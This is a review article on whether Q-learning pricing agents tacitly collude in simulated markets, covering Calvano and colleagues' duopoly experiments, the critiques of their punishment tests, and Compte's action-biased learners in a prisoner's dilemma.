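# Whether biased Q-learning pricing agents still collude, and what this means for AI agents in markets

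## Price competition, Q-learning and what an action bias is

Many sellers let software set their prices, and some of that software learns by trying prices, recording the profits and moving toward the more profitable prices. In simulated markets, two such programs often settle on prices above the competitive level without being told to or communicating with each other. In the best-known of these experiments, each program always takes the action it estimates to be best, except when it tries one at random. What happens to prices when agents also favor some actions for reasons other than their estimates? For example, a firm might instruct its pricing agent to keep its price unless there is a strong case for changing it, or a developer might train an agent to cooperate.

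Most of the experiments use Q-learning, a trial-and-error method from 1989. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, chose it partly because a few parameters describe it completely. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) cites a finding that 27 percent of companies selling repricing software report self-learning algorithms, but *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes no evidence that Q-learning in particular is widespread in business.

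### The pricing game

Two sellers offer similar products and set their prices at the same moment, round after round. Buyers take one product, the other, or neither. Calvano and colleagues describe the buyers with logit demand, a standard formula in which a cheaper product gains customers gradually instead of capturing the whole market at once. With their baseline numbers, seller 1 sells

q₁ = exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [1 + exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − p₂)/0.25)]

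and earns (p₁ − 1)·q₁. The 2 is the quality of each product, and the 1 in the profit is the cost of a unit. The 1 in the denominator accounts for buyers who walk away. The 0.25 measures how different the two products seem to buyers; a smaller number makes them closer substitutes and competition fiercer.

The Nash price in this market, at which neither seller gains in a single round by changing its own price, is 1.4729, according to den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*. Each seller then earns 0.2229 per round. The monopoly price, which maximises the sellers' joint profit, is 1.9250, and it brings each of them 0.3375, or 51 percent more. If those are the only two prices on offer, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. "Cooperate" means charging the monopoly price and "defect" means charging the Nash price:

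| Own profit | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate (1.9250) | 0.3375 | 0.1180 |
| Defect (1.4729) | 0.3679 | 0.2229 |

A seller earns more by defecting, whatever its rival does. Undercutting a cooperating rival raises the seller's profit by only 9 percent and cuts the rival's by about 65 percent. But if both sellers defect, each earns a profit of 0.2229. Calvano and colleagues allow fifteen prices, from 1.43 to 1.97, so a seller can also undercut by a small step.

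To compare outcomes across markets, they use the profit gain:

profit gain = (average profit − Nash profit) / (monopoly profit − Nash profit)

The profit gain is 0 at the Nash level and 1 at the monopoly level. Profit climbs steeply as prices rise above Nash and flattens near the monopoly price, so the profit gain is not proportional to the price increase. If both sellers charge a price halfway between Nash and monopoly, the demand formula gives each a profit of about 0.304, which is a profit gain of about 0.71. Some papers, such as *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) with its "collusion index", measure the distance in prices instead, so the two scales are not interchangeable. A small profit gain may also be meaningless, because the exact Nash price is not on the fifteen-price grid and two sellers at the first grid price above it already have a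 profit gain of about 0.12.

### Q-learning

A Q-learning agent keeps one number for each action, its Q-value: a running estimate of the long-run profit from that action. After each round it revises the number for the action it has just taken and leaves the rest alone. Compte (2023), in *Q-learning with biased policy rules*, writes the revision in a form that keeps Q-values on the same scale as the profit of one round:

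new Q(a) = (1 − α)·Q(a) + α·[(1 − δ)·profit + δ·max Q]

The learning rate α is the weight given to new evidence. At α = 0.1, each update keeps nine-tenths of the old estimate. The new evidence, shown in square brackets, combines the profit the agent has just earned with its highest current Q-value for any action, which stands in for the value of continuing. The discount factor δ sets how much weight each gets. At δ = 0.95, the value both papers use, the latest profit gets a twentieth of the weight and the future value gets the rest.

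Calvano and colleagues leave out the factor (1 − δ), so their Q-values are discounted sums of all future profits. An agent that earns 0.2229 in every round has a long-run Q-value of 0.2229 in Compte's scaling and 4.458 in theirs. The scaling doesn't affect how an agent ranks its actions, but it matters a great deal when someone adds a fixed bonus to one of them, because a bonus of 0.04 in Compte's scaling corresponds to 0.8 in theirs.

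Watkins designed Q-learning for a single decision-maker in a stable environment. When a rival is also learning, the environment is no longer stable, because the profit from a given price changes as the rival's behavior changes. No general theorem guarantees that two Q-learning agents will converge, or that they will converge on anything sensible, so this literature relies heavily on simulation.

A Q-learning agent sometimes tries actions other than its top-rated one, because otherwise it would never learn about them. Under epsilon-greedy exploration, it picks an action uniformly at random with probability epsilon and otherwise takes the one with the highest Q-value. With two actions and epsilon at 0.1, it takes the lower-rated action in 5 percent of rounds, and two independent agents both do so in about one round in 400. Compte holds epsilon constant, while Calvano and colleagues let it shrink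 toward zero. In the experiment they examine most closely, epsilon is still about 0.67 after 100,000 rounds but below 0.02 after a million.

Memory is the other large difference between the two set-ups. In Calvano and colleagues' main experiments, an agent remembers both prices from the previous round and keeps 15 Q-values for each of the 225 possible pairs, or 3,375 in all. This lets it learn a rule for responding to what its rival did. In the two-price version, the previous round has four possible outcomes, so den Boer and colleagues count sixteen possible rules. One is "grim trigger", which cooperates only if both sellers cooperated in the previous round. Another is "win-stay-lose-shift", which cooperates if both sellers made the same choice in the previous round and defects otherwise.

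A memoryless agent has a single set of Q-values, so it cannot follow such a rule. Its behaviour still depends on the past, because every undercut by the rival lowers the profit from a high price and so reduces that price's Q-value.

### The action bias

The agent described so far is what Compte calls a naive Q-learner: unless it is experimenting, it takes the action with the highest Q-value. Compte changes only that step. The agent now takes the action that maximises

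Q(a) + b·G(a)

where G says which actions the bias favours and b sets its size. With two actions, G can simply be 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. With many prices it needs more shape, and Compte sets G to the profit a seller would earn if its rival charged the same price, which favours higher prices up to the monopoly price and no further. At b = 0 the agent is a naive Q-learner again.

Suppose an agent's Q-value is 1.30 for cooperating and 1.33 for defecting. A naive agent defects, but an agent with a bias of 0.04 toward cooperating compares 1.34 with 1.33 and cooperates. In Compte's version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays each player 2 and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector gets 2.5 and a lone cooperator loses 0.5. He sets α at 0.5 in his main example. If the rival cooperates too, the Q-value of cooperating rises to about 1.332, and the agent would now cooperate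 even without the bias. If the rival defects, it falls to about 1.269. Adding the bias gives only about 1.309, still below 1.33, so the agent defects in the next round unless it happens to experiment.

By the same arithmetic, a small bias can change which action an agent chooses. Against a rival that always cooperates, the Q-values settle at 2.5 for defecting and 2.475 for cooperating. The two actions differ by half a unit of profit per round, but the latest profit has a weight of only one-twentieth, so the estimates end up 0.025 apart. Against a rival that always defects, they settle at 1 and 0.925, a gap of 0.075. A naive agent defects in both cases. An agent with a bias of 0.04 cooperates with the cooperator and defects against the defector, without remembering what either did. An agent with a bias of 0.08 cooperates with both, which leaves it open to exploitation.

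Some of the later evidence concerns other changes to a learning agent that resemble an action bias. Biased exploration alters only the random trials, for instance by drawing them mostly from low prices. This affects what the agent learns, but the agent still follows its Q-values whenever it is not experimenting. Optimistic starting values make some actions look good at first, but their direct effect wears off, whereas an action bias stays the same size however long the agent learns. At a learning rate of 0.15, a starting value keeps less than 4 percent of its weight after twenty updates.

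Altered rewards are the easiest to confuse with an action bias. The designer adds a bonus to the profit itself, and the bonus feeds into every later estimate. To match a bias of 0.04 in the example above, the bonus would have to be 0.8 per round. Against a steady cooperator, the Q-value of cooperating would then settle at 2.8, although the actual profit is 2. With an action bias, the Q-values remain estimates of profit, so they would still rank defecting first even though the agent cooperates.

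The distinction predates the work on pricing. In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) compared ways of using a human trainer's approval to guide a learning program on two standard control tasks, driving an underpowered car up a hill and balancing a pole on a cart. One method added the approval score to the reward. Another, which they named "action biasing", added it to the Q-values only when the program chose an action. Action biasing did better on both tasks, as did a method that sometimes chose actions by the trainer's preferences alone. They concluded that it is best to influence the choice without changing the learning rule. Their agents learned alone, without competitors, so the result doesn't apply directly to pricing. Knox and Stone also reduced the bias as training went on, whereas Compte's is permanent.

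### What sellers can observe

Economists classify repeated games by their monitoring, meaning what a seller can observe of its rival's actions, directly or through its own profits. Under perfect monitoring, each seller sees the rival's price. Calvano and colleagues assume this and consider it reasonable for many online marketplaces. Amazon, for example, lets sellers look up the current and past prices of any product. Under imperfect public monitoring, sellers cannot see each other's prices but receive the same noisy signal, such as a market-wide sales figure that might drop because someone cut a price or because demand was weak. Under imperfect private monitoring, each seller has only its own noisy signal, such as its own sales, and does not know what the other has seen.

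In the classical theory, whether signals are public or private makes a large difference. Sellers who see the same signal can use it to start and end a price war together. If signals are private, one seller may begin to retaliate when the other has seen nothing unusual.

The type of monitoring can affect even a memoryless Q-learner, which ignores the rival's price when it can see it, because noise still reaches the agent through its profits. Compte models this by making each round's payoff random, with a good payoff more likely when more players cooperate. The players' estimates tend to rise and fall together in the version where both share the same random draw, but can diverge in the version where each has its own.

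### High prices and collusion

A supracompetitive price is any price above the Nash price, whatever causes it. Tacit collusion is the narrower case in which prices stay high without agreement or communication because each seller's behaviour makes undercutting unattractive. Most economists in this field follow the legal and economic scholar Joseph Harrington in holding that collusion requires a reward-punishment scheme, in which sellers respond to a price cut with low prices for a time and then return to high ones. Calvano and colleagues write that high prices alone are "not, per se, genuine proof of collusion". Their reason is partly practical, since programs that charge high prices only because they have failed to find a better option would probably not stay in use for long, whereas programs that have found the best reply to each other could.

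According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, such a scheme must respond to departures from the established prices in a way that makes departing unprofitable. The threat must also be credible, meaning that carrying it out is in the punisher's own interest. Researchers usually test for this by forcing one agent to cut its price for a round and observing how the other responds. The result is weaker evidence of punishment than it appears, because den Boer and colleagues show that strategies without punishment can produce the same pattern of falling and recovering prices.

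High prices can also arise without threats of retaliation. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) obtains them from simple programs that fit a wrong model of demand and set prices based on it. Q-learners without memory can also reach high prices, a result often called "spurious" collusion. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) lists conditions that earlier work had linked to this result, including a low rate of experimentation and updating only the estimated value of the action just taken. Buyers pay the same price whatever the label, but the distinction matters for remedies because a regulator who looks only for retaliation will miss high prices that don't depend on it.

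It is hard to say whether biased agents without memory collude. They cannot store a rule for punishing a rival, but if a rival keeps undercutting, the Q-value of the high price eventually falls too far for the bias to make up the difference, and the agent cuts its own price. Whether this response comes soon enough and lasts long enough to make undercutting unprofitable depends on the pair of agents. Compte uses the term collusion for a different reason, which is that neither seller could earn more by choosing a different bias from a short list. This is an equilibrium condition, but a weaker one than Harrington's definition suggests, because it does not rule out that a pricing strategy outside the biased Q-learning family would beat both agents.

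## Calvano and colleagues' duopoly: high prices without any bias

Naive Q-learners can reach high prices without any bias. In the experiment that made this widely known, Calvano and colleagues had two identical agents play the pricing game described above, with fifteen prices to choose from and a memory of one round. Each price's starting Q-value is what it would earn in the long run against a rival that chose at random. The agents choose entirely at random at first, then experiment less over time. In round t, an agent picks a random price with probability exp(−βt), where β sets how fast experimentation fades.

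Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of β and the learning rate and ran 1,000 sessions for each. Most of their detailed results use a learning rate of 0.15 and a β of 0.000004. With that β, random trials alone visit each of the 3,375 Q-values about twenty times before they die out.

A session ended when neither agent's preferred price had changed in any of the 225 states for 100,000 rounds. Nearly all sessions met this condition, after about 400,000 rounds when experimentation faded fast, several million when it faded slowly, and 850,000 on average at the midpoint. Prices almost always ended above the Nash price of 1.47 and seldom reached the monopoly price of 1.93. The profit gain was between 0.70 and 0.90 across the range of settings and averaged 0.85 in the setting studied in detail. If both sellers charge the same price, a profit gain of 0.85 means a price of about 1.77.

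In 28 percent of the detailed sessions, both sellers held the same constant price, and in 37 percent they held different constant prices. In the rest, prices cycled, most often repeating every two rounds.

### More sellers, unequal costs and random demand

Calvano and colleagues then changed the market one feature at a time and kept the learning settings fixed:

| Market | Profit gain |
|---|---|
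| Baseline: two identical sellers | 0.85 |
| Three sellers | 0.64 |
| Four sellers | 0.56 |
| One seller's unit cost halved | 0.76 |
| One seller's unit cost cut to a quarter | 0.71 |
| Random demand, smaller shocks | 0.80 |
| Random demand, larger shocks | 0.70 |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | below 0.60 |
| Identical products | above 0.77 |
| 100 prices instead of 15 | 0.70 |

The profit gain falls with more sellers partly because each agent has more to learn from the same amount of experimentation. A third seller enlarges each agent's table from 3,375 Q-values to around 50,000, and a fourth enlarges it to more than 750,000. When the researchers let three agents experiment for longer and learn more gradually, the profit gain rose to about 0.75.

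When the sellers had unequal costs, the less efficient one got more than its share of the extra profit. Joint profit would be highest if the low-cost seller took a larger part of the market, but the other seller would then earn less, and the game has no way to compensate it. Calvano and colleagues therefore think that the agents coordinate about as well as they do with equal costs, but on an outcome with lower total profit.

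In the random-demand test, the appeal of buying nothing took one of three values each round, and the agents set their prices without knowing which. They could still see each other's prices afterwards. In a later experiment, the same researchers hid those prices. Random entry and exit were the most disruptive. Fewer than 10 percent of those sessions ended with each agent playing a best reply to the others, and undercutting was profitable in a sizeable fraction of cases.

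Two further checks suggest that the high prices depend on the agents' memory and on how much they value future profits. When the discount factor fell to 0.35, so that future profits mattered little, the profit gain dropped to 0.16. Agents without memory earned only slightly more than the coarse price grid alone would give them. Since neither kind of agent can sustain collusion in theory, Calvano and colleagues conclude that their agents price competitively when that is the only rational course. However, memoryless agents that experiment less can still keep prices up, because their estimates rise and fall together.

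### The forced price cut

High prices could simply mean that the agents had missed a chance to earn more by undercutting. To test this, Calvano and colleagues forced one agent in each settled pair to cut its price for one round, to the price that would earn it the most in that round. The other agent kept following its learned rule, and the forced agent returned to its own learned rule in the next round.

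After one agent was forced to cut its price, prices fell and then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven rounds. When both agents had settled at 1.78, the rival's next price was about 1.54 on average, whatever the size of the cut, and the agent that had made the cut priced just above its rival. The cut raised that agent's profit for one round but lowered its discounted profit by 3 to 4 percent on average. It was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases.

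Calvano and colleagues interpret this pattern as a reward-punishment scheme. After a small forced price cut, both prices dropped further in the next round, below the level of the cut itself. They argue that punishment would explain this further drop, whereas a system drifting back to its resting point would not produce it. They also found that the profit gain was higher in settings where the rival cut its price more deeply, with a correlation of 0.76.

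If this is punishment, it is mild and short. None of the pairs learned the grim trigger. The researchers attribute this to experimentation, since under that strategy a random trial would eventually set off a permanent price war, so only rules that lead back to high prices can last. In 92 percent of sessions, prices returned to high levels from all 225 possible states.

They also checked whether each agent was playing a best reply to the other's final rule. At the prices the pairs actually charged, both agents did so in about half the sessions. The loss from not playing a best reply was small, averaging 0.2 percent of discounted profit across all sessions. Averaged over all 225 states, including those that a settled pair never visits, the loss was 1.8 percent. Very few pairs played best replies in every state, a condition called subgame-perfect equilibrium that would make the threat fully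 credible.

### Forcing the price up instead

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of agents. They trained each pair for two million rounds and then froze the agents, which kept following their tables but no longer revised them. The price index, the price-based counterpart of the profit gain, averaged 0.67, which corresponds to a price of about 1.78. This agrees closely with Calvano and colleagues' result, because their 0.85 measures profits rather than prices. Forcing one agent to cut its price also gave the same result as before. The rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, prices returned to their earlier path in 1,006, and the cut was unprofitable in 92 percent.

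Next they forced one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level for one round. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the rival dropped its price, to about 1.51 on average, much as it had after a cut, and then both prices recovered. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, had already observed price wars after price rises. They also found that agents sometimes settle on outcomes worse than the Nash equilibrium and punish deviations from those too.

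Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) argue in *Algorithmic collusion* that punishing a rival for raising its price still counts as collusion, because a grim-trigger seller responds to every departure from the collusive price, including increases. It is hard to see why a cartel would punish a member for charging more, and they find it puzzling that agents would learn to do this by trial and error. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that a punishment rule need not distinguish price rises from cuts, so testing how agents respond to a price rise can't settle whether they are colluding.

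Both responses have a simpler explanation. When Calvano and colleagues averaged the learned rules across sessions, the average rule was nearly flat, at fairly competitive prices. An agent charges a high price in the one situation it has learned well and, on average, a low price elsewhere. Any disturbance takes the pair out of that situation, so prices fall. This would also explain the further drop after a small cut. Within a single table, the entries look almost arbitrary. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that the rank correlation between an agent's next price and its rival's last price averaged only 0.18, ranging from −0.70 to 0.84 across agents. As experimentation fades, the pair visits fewer states, and the rest of the table keeps its old values.

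The return to high prices is just as indiscriminate. Two frozen agents with a one-round memory have 225 possible states, each always followed by the same next state, so play must end at a fixed pair of prices or in a cycle. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, every state led to the same ending, so prices in those pairs recover from any disturbance. For comparison, the researchers filled tables with random numbers. Pairs of these random tables returned to their earlier prices in 70 percent of trials and took 14 rounds on average, against 99 percent and 5 rounds for the trained pairs. Training clearly makes the return more frequent and faster, but a return to high prices is weak evidence of a scheme. Calvano and colleagues had described much the same finding, their 92 percent, as agents restarting cooperation.

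The frozen agents also did badly against programmed opponents. One opponent was a grim-trigger seller, which cooperates until it is undercut and then never cooperates again. Within four rounds, 77 percent of the agents undercut it and set off a permanent price war. The price index averaged 0.16 over nine programmed opponents and varied little with the opponent's behaviour. It was 0.12 against a seller that always charged the Nash price and 0.22 against one that always charged the monopoly price. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote working punishment rules by hand into tables of the same size, so table size was not the obstacle. But a frozen agent cannot learn from the price war it has started, so the test shows only what the agent had already learned. An agent that was still learning might do better.

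### The same pattern without an equilibrium

Den Boer and colleagues had already constructed a case in which the forced cut gives the wrong answer. In the two-price version of the market, sellers A and B both defect after a round in which only A defected, and both cooperate otherwise.

If A is forced to defect once, both defect in the next round and cooperate again in the round after. A gains 0.0304 in the first round and loses 0.1146 in the second, so the defection is unprofitable at any discount factor above about 0.27. This looks just like punishment followed by forgiveness, even though the two rules are not an equilibrium. A never responds when B undercuts, so B could defect forever and earn 0.3679 a round instead of 0.3375.

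In this example, forcing B to cut its price would expose the problem. With fifteen prices, an agent can deviate in far more ways. Den Boer and colleagues argue that researchers should at least test lasting price changes as well as one-round cuts.

They also simulated Q-learners in the two-price market, where they could identify every equilibrium. Only two kinds of equilibrium include punishment, and pairs of sellers reached one of these in 43 percent of runs (41 percent win-stay-lose-shift and 2.4 percent grim trigger). In another 3.6 percent, both sellers learned to always defect. The remaining 53 percent or so settled on pairs of rules that were not an equilibrium. Yet both sellers charged the high price about 75 percent of the time, so many of the high prices must have come from pairs that were not in equilibrium. We don't know whether the proportions would be similar with fifteen prices,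 because nobody can list all the equilibria of that game.

### Meeting a stranger

A firm would probably train its pricing agent in a simulation before using it on customers, and the agent would then face rivals it had never trained with. Calvano and colleagues tested this by putting their trained agents into new pairs, with random experimentation switched off but learning left on. The profit gain fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, and they concluded that coordination is "almost completely pair-specific". The profit gain then recovered to somewhat below its old level, in less than a tenth of the time the original training took. With experimentation switched back on, it returned to its original level.

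In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) paired frozen agents with new rivals in a version of the market with twenty prices. The agents earned Nash-level profits on average, however long they played. In a separate test, the new rival also had a different unit cost from the old one, and the average profit gain was 72 percent lower than in training. When the researchers switched learning back on, the profit gain became fairly high again, but only after a great many rounds.

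Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the same collapse on the original fifteen-price grid. Across 2,000 matchings between agents from different pairs, the price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13, and 7 percent of the matchings priced below Nash. The index was still only 0.14 when the agents came from pairs that had settled on the same price, so different preferred prices don't explain the fall. The pairs differ in the rest of the Q-table, which determines how an agent responds to something unexpected.

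Lopes de Moraes and De Losso infer that a regulator could lower prices by disturbing the pairing, for instance through the entry of a new seller. This follows directly if the agents have stopped learning. If firms leave learning on, prices fall only temporarily, although relearning takes tens of thousands of rounds, or at least two years at one price change an hour.

Eschenbaum and colleagues also found a way to keep prices high when agents meet new rivals. They let each agent remember its own last price but not its rival's. In the markets with higher costs, the agents still earned high profits in training, and they did almost exactly as well against agents they had not trained with. A frozen agent of this kind cannot retaliate, because nothing its rival does affects its next price, so punishment is not what keeps prices high in those markets. An action bias is similar in that it also belongs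 to a single agent and stays with that agent when it meets a new rival.

### The best possible deviation

The forced price cut covers only one deviation, in which a seller undercuts once and then goes back to its old rule. A seller trying to profit from undercutting could plan further ahead. If its rival's pricing rule is frozen, each pair of prices determines what the rival will charge next, so the seller faces an ordinary planning problem with 225 states. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso solved this problem exactly for all 2,048 agents using dynamic programming, a standard method for finding the plan with the highest discounted profit.

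The best plan earned on average 17.5 percent more than the agent's actual strategy. The median gain was 16.2 percent and the maximum was 93.7 percent. Only 124 agents were already playing a best reply, and only one pair had both agents doing so. The one-round price cut did lose money in the same population, gaining 0.035 at first and then losing 0.208 in discounted profit. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the agents' behaviour deters only "the deviation no optimizer would choose".

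This seems to contradict Calvano and colleagues, who found mutual best replies in half their sessions. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the two calculations measure different things. As they read it, the earlier one calculates what an agent could gain by changing a single price and then returning to its own rule, and it covers only the prices the pair actually charges. An agent might gain nothing that way and still profit from undercutting and then answering the rival's low price with a response that isn't in its own table.

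Small losses also add up. The earlier study's average loss was 1.8 percent over all 225 states. With a discount factor of 0.95, a plan that gained 1.8 percent in every round would be worth 0.018/(1 − 0.95), or 36 percent, in total. A real plan would not pass through average states, but a gain of 17.5 percent is well within the range implied by the earlier figures. This depends on that reading of the calculation. If Calvano and colleagues instead assumed the best possible play after the first step, half their sessions were true equilibria and the two studies do conflict.

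Differences in training could also matter, because Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained for a fixed two million rounds and restarted play from a random state every 10,000. To check this, they trained five more pairs under the original conditions, without restarts and until the agents' rules were stable. The one-round price cut did not raise profit in any of the five, but the best plan still gained 10.4 percent. Five pairs are too few to estimate the gain precisely, though the drop from 17.5 percent suggests that the main result overstates it somewhat.

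Their other robustness check is less convincing. They refined the price grid while keeping the training at two million rounds, and the price index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50, 0.24 with 100 and 0.23 with 200. They take this to support their account that coordination weakens when the same amount of experimentation is spread over more states. But a table for 200 prices has eight million Q-values, so at least three-quarters never received an update. An index of 0.24 corresponds to a price of about 1.58, which den Boer and colleagues calculate is the best price on the fifteen-price grid against a rival that chooses at random. On the finest grids, the agents may have learned little beyond how to price against random play. Calvano and colleagues waited for stable behaviour and still found a profit gain of 0.70 with 100 prices. If both agents charged 1.58, the gain would be only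 about 0.37.

A real competitor could in principle discover the profitable plan from its own profits, without seeing the rival's table, if it were patient and kept experimenting. Against a frozen agent the environment is stable, which is the case Q-learning was designed for. Two agents that learn together and stop experimenting together don't get that opportunity.

### Learning time

Den Boer and colleagues also object that, even if the punishment were real, the collusive profits would arrive far too late to matter to the firm. The agents need at least 400,000 rounds to settle, but with the model's discount factor of 0.95, all the profits after round 165 together add less than 0.1 percent to a firm's discounted total.

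During the first 165 rounds the agents price almost entirely at random. They earn more than the Nash profit in that time, 0.2799 a round against 0.2229, but only because thirteen of the fifteen prices on the grid are above the Nash price. On a grid centred on the Nash price, random pricing would earn 0.1723. A higher discount factor would give later profits more weight, but in the two-price market the share of pairs that reached a collusive equilibrium went to zero as the discount factor approached 1.

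How much this matters for real firms depends on how long a round lasts. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, points out that even a discount factor of 0.99 per half-hour would reduce a profit one year away to about 10⁻⁷⁷ of its value today. No firm discounts the future that steeply, so the 165-round limit is mostly a feature of the simulation. The time needed for 850,000 rounds is a more serious obstacle. They take 97 years at one price change an hour, and eight years at one every five minutes.

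Faster algorithms shorten the learning time considerably. Frick used soft actor-critic agents, in which neural networks estimate the value of every possible price, so that each observation also revises the estimates for similar prices. The agents maximise average profit and need no discount factor. In a duopoly like the one above, they could reach collusive prices within 50,000 rounds, or about six years at one round an hour. In 36 percent of simulations, learned punishments made a one-round deviation unprofitable, though den Boer and colleagues and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso consider this kind of test too weak. In the other simulations, deviating typically raised profit by only a few hundredths of a percent, which gives a firm little reason to deviate.

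Firms also need a reason to choose Q-learning. Den Boer and colleagues replaced one of the two Q-learners with Exp3, a well-known method that shifts probability toward actions that have done well so far. They scored each firm by a version of the profit gain that discounts profits from the first round on. With a discount factor of 0.9999, switching to Exp3 raised a firm's score from 0.49 to 0.62 and cut its Q-learning rival's from 0.49 to 0.26. At 0.95, the choice of method made almost no difference because neither method had time to learn.

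In the version that *Management Science* published in 2026, den Boer and colleagues add that the result requires competitors to adopt the same algorithm at the same time, with the same settings and price options. They think this much synchronisation points to an explicit cartel agreement, which competition law already covers. They leave open whether some other algorithm could learn to collude quickly enough to matter. Calvano and colleagues had listed the speed of learning and the mixing of different algorithms as unsolved problems.

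### Genuine and spurious collusion

Calvano and colleagues have defended their reading by comparing their agents with ones that plainly fail to learn. In *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2021) call collusion genuine when a reward-punishment scheme sustains the high prices, and spurious when the agents keep prices high because they have overlooked the chance to earn more by cutting them.

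In their 2023 paper, Calvano and colleagues illustrate the difference in a simpler market, where the products are identical, a unit costs 1 and buyers will pay up to 2. They compared agents that experiment at random with agents given optimistic starting values, a design from other economists' work in which the agent tries one price after another because each earns less than its initial estimate. Memoryless agents that experimented at random ended up charging about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost, while those with optimistic starting values charged far more. The same difference appeared among agents that had a memory but gave almost no weight to future profits.

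Patient agents that had a memory and experimented at random earned more than 80 percent of the monopoly profit. When the researchers forced a price cut, these agents punished it, while the memoryless and short-sighted agents with optimistic starting values did not.

This is good evidence that high prices can arise in two ways, and that patience and memory matter for one of them. It doesn't answer the objection about the best possible deviation, because the 2023 paper again identifies punishment by forcing a price cut. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso use that paper's terms to describe their own result, calling the collusion genuine with respect to the one-round cut and spurious with respect to the best plan.

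Several teams have reproduced the high prices, which survive most changes to the market as long as the agents train together. The dispute is about what deters a seller from undercutting. Neither side denies that a seller almost always loses money if it cuts its price for one round and then returns to its old rule. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculate that a seller that planned its deviation against a frozen rival could gain 10 to 17 percent. The trained agents never try this because they have almost stopped experimenting by the time their prices settle.

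## Compte's prisoner's dilemma: a small bias toward cooperation

The agents in Compte's experiments have no memory and never stop experimenting. Without a bias they mostly defect, and Compte traces this to a weakness that Q-learning has even when only one agent is learning.

### One agent in a Q-trap

In Compte's opening example, a Q-learning agent plays against a machine whose state, good or bad, the agent cannot see. While the agent cooperates, a good state turns bad with probability 0.01 per round, and a bad state turns good with probability 0.05. While the agent defects, a good state turns bad with probability 0.05, and a bad state stays bad. Cooperating earns 2 in the good state and −0.5 in the bad one, while defecting earns 1 in both.

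An agent that always cooperated would find the machine in its good state five-sixths of the time and earn about 1.58 per round, while one that always defected would earn 1. Compte started a Q-learner in the bad state, with a slightly lower Q-value for cooperating than for defecting. He ran it for 100,000 rounds and averaged its profit over the last 80,000. Across twelve combinations of learning rate (0.1 to 0.5) and exploration (0.1 to 0.4), the agent earned between 0.88 and 1.05 per round, and in several of them it earned less than the 1 it would have earned by always defecting.

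The update rule explains why the agent gets stuck. After a long spell of defecting in the bad state, its Q-value for defecting is 1. Each trial of cooperation in that state pulls its Q-value for cooperating toward 0.05 × (−0.5) + 0.95 × 1, or 0.925. A trial in the good state pulls it toward 1.05. At a learning rate of 0.1, the agent needs nine trials in the good state to raise this Q-value from 0.925 to above 1. But if the agent goes back to defecting after each trial, the good state lasts only about 20 rounds, and with epsilon at 0.1 the agent cooperates about once in that time. While defecting, it also can't tell that the machine has recovered, because its payoff is 1 in either state.

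More exploration and faster learning get the agent out of defection, but they also make it return sooner. At a learning rate of 0.3, three trials are enough to get out, and with epsilon at 0.4 the agent makes about five while the good state lasts. At that epsilon, though, the agent defects in a fifth of rounds even when it prefers to cooperate, so the good state ends after about 55 rounds on average, compared with 83 at an epsilon of 0.1.

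Fast learning also makes the agent give up on cooperation quickly. Suppose the machine has just turned bad and the agent's Q-values are 1.5 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting. At a learning rate of 0.1, the agent keeps cooperating for about ten rounds before it prefers defecting, and the machine has a 40 percent chance of recovering in that time. At a learning rate of 0.5, the agent gives up after about two rounds, and the machine's chance of recovering by then is 10 percent.

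Compte also weakened the trap by raising the payoff from cooperating in the bad state to 0.5. The Q-learner then earned between 1.22 and 1.45, less than the 1.75 it would have earned by always cooperating. When he also raised the payoff from defecting in the good state to 2.5, the range fell to between 1.07 and 1.26. Here, a round of cooperation may bring the machine back to its good state just before the agent defects again. The agent then earns 2.5, which raises its estimated value of defecting above that of cooperating, and its defections soon return the machine to the bad state.

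In the original example, an action bias slightly above 0.075 would help. The agent would keep cooperating even at the bottom of the trap, until the machine recovered. But against a rival that always defects, the same bias would lower the agent's payoff in every round. The Q-values settle at 1 for defecting and 0.925 for cooperating in both situations, so the agent can't use them to determine whether continued cooperation will raise its payoff.

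### Two agents without a bias

With two learners, each acts as the machine for the other. Compte's main example is the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, in which mutual cooperation gives each agent 2 and mutual defection gives each 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 2.5 and the cooperator gets −0.5, which add up to 2, the same total as under mutual defection. The average payoff per agent minus 1 is therefore the share of rounds in which both cooperate.

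He started both agents with a Q-value of 0.95 for cooperating and 1 for defecting and ran each setting 90 times for 10,000 rounds. At a learning rate of 0.5, the results were:

| Exploration (epsilon) | Runs that escaped mutual defection | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 4% | 1.02 |
| 0.05 | 27% | 1.11 |
| 0.075 | 67% | 1.18 |
| 0.1 | 92% | 1.16 |
| 0.15 | 100% | 1.10 |
| 0.2 | 100% | 1.07 |

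As in the single-agent case, exploration makes escape easier but doesn't make cooperation last. At an epsilon of 0.2, every run escapes, but the agents cooperate with each other only 7 percent of the time.

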